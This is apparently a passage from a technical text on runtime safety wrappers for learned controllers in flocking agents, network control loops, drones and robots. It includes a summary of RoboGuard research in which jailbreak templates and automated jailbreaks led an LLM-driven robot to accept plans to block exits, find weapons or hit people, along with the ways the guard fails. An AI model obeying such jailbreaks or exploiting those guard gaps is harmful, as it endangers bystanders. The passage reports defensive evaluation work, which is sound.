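Each pair of agents has a limit on a combination of their accelerations. The design divides this limit equally between the two agents, so they don't need to negotiate over who gives way. If both keep to their parts, the pair stays safe, and the whole group is safe as long as every pair is.

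The simulation used 15 agents with a standard flocking rule as the unverified controller. Without wrappers, the agents repeatedly came too close to each other during about the first 40 seconds. With wrappers, they never did, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The fallbacks were in control only 2.47% of the time.

But this guarantee requires every agent to run the wrapper, have the same dynamics and sense its neighbours accurately, and roads and public airspace contain many agents without wrappers. Suppose two agents are 3.25 apart and approaching at full speed, and only one has a wrapper. If the other keeps going, the wrapped agent has to slow down and reverse to match its speed. By the time it does, the gap has shrunk by 25/10 = 2.5 to 0.75, below the minimum of 2.

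Crowding can also be a problem. Each fallback needs an acceleration that satisfies the agent's part of the limit for all its neighbours at once. The proof assumes one exists, but an agent with others closing in from every side may not have one. Mehmood and colleagues had not yet tried the design on real machines or on groups of different machines.

### Controllers that share a network

Mehmood and colleagues also used their design to keep voltages within limits in a small simulated power grid. Known equations relate each unit's output to the voltage, so the researchers could calculate a recoverable set. A phone network has no such equation for how much traffic its users will create in the next ten minutes, and several learned controllers may change its settings at the same time.

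In their survey *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe how decisions that are acceptable separately can conflict. For example, one controller may switch off radio equipment to save energy when traffic is low, while another predicts a rise in traffic and needs the same equipment.

A check can also go out of date. Suppose a cell is carrying 70 megabits per second and has two transmitters that can carry 100 each. The energy controller requests to switch one off, and the monitor approves because the other can handle the traffic. Before the command takes effect, a neighbouring cell also switches off a transmitter and passes on 40 megabits per second of its own traffic. Once the first cell's transmitter is off, that cell has to carry 110 megabits per second with a capacity of 100.

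A wrapper around a single energy controller could work fairly well, because it could fall back on leaving everything switched on. That fallback doesn't settle conflicts between the controllers that handle calls, data and repairs, because these controllers may each need the same capacity.

Belter and Głąbowski propose a shared layer that records the conditions behind each decision and checks them again before the command takes effect. If two commands conflict, the layer can change, delay or reject one of them. For example, it might reduce a transmitter's power instead of switching it off. If it finds a conflict after the command has taken effect, it may have to undo the command.

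The layer also has to be fast. According to the survey, some of these control loops run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the check has to share that time with the decision and its execution. If a 10-millisecond loop needs 6 milliseconds for the decision and 2 for execution, 2 are left for the check. With 50 controllers, there are 1,225 pairs that might conflict. At 5 microseconds per pair, comparing them all takes about 6 milliseconds, three times what is available. If only 100 pairs share equipment, comparing only those takes half a millisecond.

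This shortcut works only if engineers have a complete record of which controllers depend on what, and learned controllers don't come with a list of the assumptions behind their decisions. When the record is incomplete, Belter and Głąbowski suggest treating a decision as valid only while the conditions under which it was made stay the same. Conditions in a busy network change constantly, so this could block a large share of useful decisions. The proposal is an early design, and they leave its speed and reliability to be tested in experiments.

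### Machines too small for a second computer

A separate computer isolates the wrapper most cleanly, but a small drone may not be able to carry one. Suppose a drone weighs 250 grams, uses 40 watts to hover and can fly for 30 minutes. The wrapper's computer, positioning receiver and mounting add 50 grams and use 3 watts. The power needed to hover grows roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so the drone now needs about 56 watts in total and can fly for less than 22 minutes.

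The same equipment on a 5-kilogram drone that uses 750 watts would shorten a 30-minute flight by about half a minute.

Designers of small drones can run the wrapper on the existing processor and accept a weaker partition. They can also put the monitor on the ground, which makes the radio link part of the trusted base.

Small machines cause less damage. At 10 metres per second, a 250-gram drone has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy and a 5-kilogram drone has 250. A drone that can hardly hurt anyone may not need a wrapper with the strongest guarantees.

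### Planners built on language models

Some robots use a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, to turn a request into a series of actions. An ordinary wrapper can limit the robot's speed, its force and the places it may enter. But a robot that stays within these limits can still get someone killed by parking in front of a fire exit.

Whether a task is harmful depends on its context. A robot can safely fetch a hammer for somebody who wants to hang a picture, but not for somebody who wants to attack a colleague. No short program can distinguish these cases from the robot's movements.

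Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a second language model to help with this. Their design, RoboGuard, works in three steps:

1. The designers give the second model general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a description of what the robot can do.
2. As the robot explores, the model combines the rules with the robot's current map. It writes precise restrictions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One might forbid the robot to go to the place where a person is standing.
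3. Conventional software checks the proposed plan against these restrictions, one action at a time. If the plan violates them, the software replaces it with one that doesn't.

People can often defeat a language model's safety training with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks. The second model never receives the user's request, so a user can't easily jailbreak it into ignoring the rules.

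Ravichandran and colleagues asked a simulated robot to carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon and colliding with a person. They worded each request in ten ways and tried each wording in three kinds of surroundings, which gave 210 trials per method. The table shows how often the robot accepted a harmful plan.

| How the researchers made the request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
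|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a template designed to prevent refusals | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With an automated jailbreak developed against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With an automated jailbreak developed against RoboGuard, with access to its internal state and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreak succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Even with a failure rate of 2.3%, RoboGuard would get through 35 trials without a failure about 44% of the time, so this result doesn't show that it is more reliable on real robots.

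Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the software in the third step always produces a plan that obeys the restrictions, but not that the restrictions are right. RoboGuard failed when the second model left something out, and some trials depended on that model identifying a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the restrictions, the share of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

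RoboGuard therefore has an unverified language model in its trusted base. In the experiments, the planner and the guard both used GPT-4o. Hiding the user's request from the guard protects it against persuasion, but if GPT-4o doesn't recognise an object as dangerous, the planner and the guard may both miss it.

The map is another weak point. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let it explore at first, because the map contained no people, and added a restriction once the robot found someone. If the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added that restriction.

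RoboGuard is a very useful filter, but with a failure rate of 5.2%, or about one in 20, it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a fence monitor does. A robot that uses it should still have ordinary limits on speed and force.

Software agents with open internet access are even harder to wrap. A robot can act only through motors and radios that engineers can count, but incidents in 2026 showed how difficult it is to list every channel through which these agents can act.

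### What the remedies cost

Engineers who can't wrap a whole application can often change it until they can wrap more of it. Each change has a price.

One option is to narrow the system's operational domain. The hospital could use its system only for one common infection in otherwise healthy adults, where guidelines list a few acceptable drugs. A monitor can then check that the system chose a drug on the list. Everyone else still needs a doctor, and someone has to confirm that each patient belongs in the group. If that requires a difficult diagnosis, the hospital has gained little.

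One option is to **limit the function's authority**. A robot that moves at a quarter of its normal speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, so its mistakes do much less harm. But it also takes four times as long to get anywhere, including the many times when it makes no mistakes.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends **splitting off the checkable part** of systems that use large general-purpose models, including language models. The model may interpret a scene or propose a plan, but it doesn't control the machine directly, and other software checks its output wherever somebody can specify what a correct output is. This requires explicit interfaces, such as a list of objects with positions and uncertainties, and the paper warns that information can get lost at each one. If the list gives only a pedestrian's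 position, for example, the planner has no information about whether she is looking at her phone.

**Adding an independent sensor** works when the sensor can measure the danger directly, as lidar does for large obstacles. It adds weight and expense, and can cause more nuisance interventions. If either of two monitors can stop a machine, and each does so needlessly once every ten hours, the machine stops needlessly about every five hours.

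One option is to **have a person approve the system's proposals**, because a person can judge whether a task makes sense and no short program can. This requires that the machine can wait safely for the answer and that the person has enough information and time. People also lose concentration, so someone who reviews 1,000 proposals a day, of which 999 are fine, may well approve the bad one too.

**Engineers could try to verify the function itself.** If they could prove that the network never issues a dangerous command, they wouldn't need a wrapper for it. The National Academies report that researchers test the leading verification tools on small sets of small images. The most precise methods divide a proof into cases, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of divisions. If each division doubles the number of cases, 20 divisions produce about a million and 40 about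 a trillion. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to large general-purpose models.

A proof also needs a precisely stated property to prove. Many tools prove that small changes to an image's pixels won't change the network's answer, but the National Academies point out that changes such as different weather often can't be described as small pixel changes. Verification is therefore most practical for small networks with few inputs, and engineers who shrink a network to verify it may lose the performance they chose it for.

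### A delivery drone with half a wrapper

A delivery drone shows how these remedies can work together. Suppose a 7-kilogram drone carries parcels from a depot to people's gardens. A neural network steers it along a route and then uses camera images to choose a place to land. (The figures in this example are invented.)

Engineers can fully wrap the drone's route following. They survey a corridor for buildings and cables, and the aviation authority keeps other aircraft out of it, so the monitor has to check only position, speed and battery charge. The monitor runs on a separate computer that has its own positioning receiver and the only connection to the motors. If a check fails, the drone brakes, hovers and flies to the nearest of several prepared landing pads.

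The battery check uses a running total, much like the rover's. The drone uses 900 watts and flies at 15 metres per second, or 10 against the strongest wind allowed. If the nearest pad is 3 kilometres away, flying there against that wind takes 300 seconds and 75 watt-hours, and landing uses another 10 watt-hours. The drone must leave the garden with at least 85 watt-hours left, so if it arrives with 130, it can spend three minutes there. When the monitor makes the drone leave, the verified route to the pad must also replace the network's route, which might include a detour.

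The choice of landing site is harder. With a lidar scanner pointing down, the monitor can check several things:

- The site is inside the customer's plot, with a margin for positioning error.
- The ground is nearly level.
- Nothing on it is more than 20 centimetres wide and high. From a height of 10 metres, laser beams half a degree apart hit the ground about 9 centimetres apart, so at least two would hit an object of that width in each direction.
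- The drone has enough charge to climb away again.

A taut pool cover, a sheet of glass over a vegetable bed, or wet concrete can pass every one of these checks. To reject them, the monitor would have to recognise what the surface is, which again takes a learned system.

The monitor also can't guarantee that the landing site stays clear. A drone descending at 1 metre per second takes two seconds to cover the last 2 metres, and in that time a child running at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres. The monitor can keep scanning and make the drone climb if anything approaches, but in a small garden the child may reach the drone before it can climb away.

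How much the partial wrapper helps depends on how many bad choices it can detect. Suppose the network chooses a bad site in one delivery out of 1,000, the lidar can measure the problem in 80% of those cases, and the monitor catches 99% of the cases the lidar can measure. The drone then lands on a bad site about once in 4,800 deliveries. A perfect lidar monitor would only improve this to one in 5,000, because it still couldn't detect the other 20%.

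A person could look at each site before the drone descends. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of the remaining bad sites, the rate falls to about one in 48,000. With 200 drones each making three deliveries an hour, there are 600 sites to review every hour. At 20 seconds each, that is 3 hours and 20 minutes of work, so the company needs at least four reviewers on duty, and more for busy periods. If a reviewer is late, the drone can hover until the battery check sends it away.

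The company could also deliver only to sites that somebody has inspected in advance. This would avoid pool covers and glass but not children, and customers without a suitable garden would lose the service.

The drone could instead stay 20 metres up, keeping its propellers away from people, and lower the parcel on a line. A 2-kilogram parcel descending at 1 metre per second has 1 joule of kinetic energy. The network still chooses the spot, but most of its mistakes would get the parcel wet rather than injure someone. Lowering the parcel uses extra battery charge, and the line can catch on a tree, so the wrapper needs a verified way to cut it.
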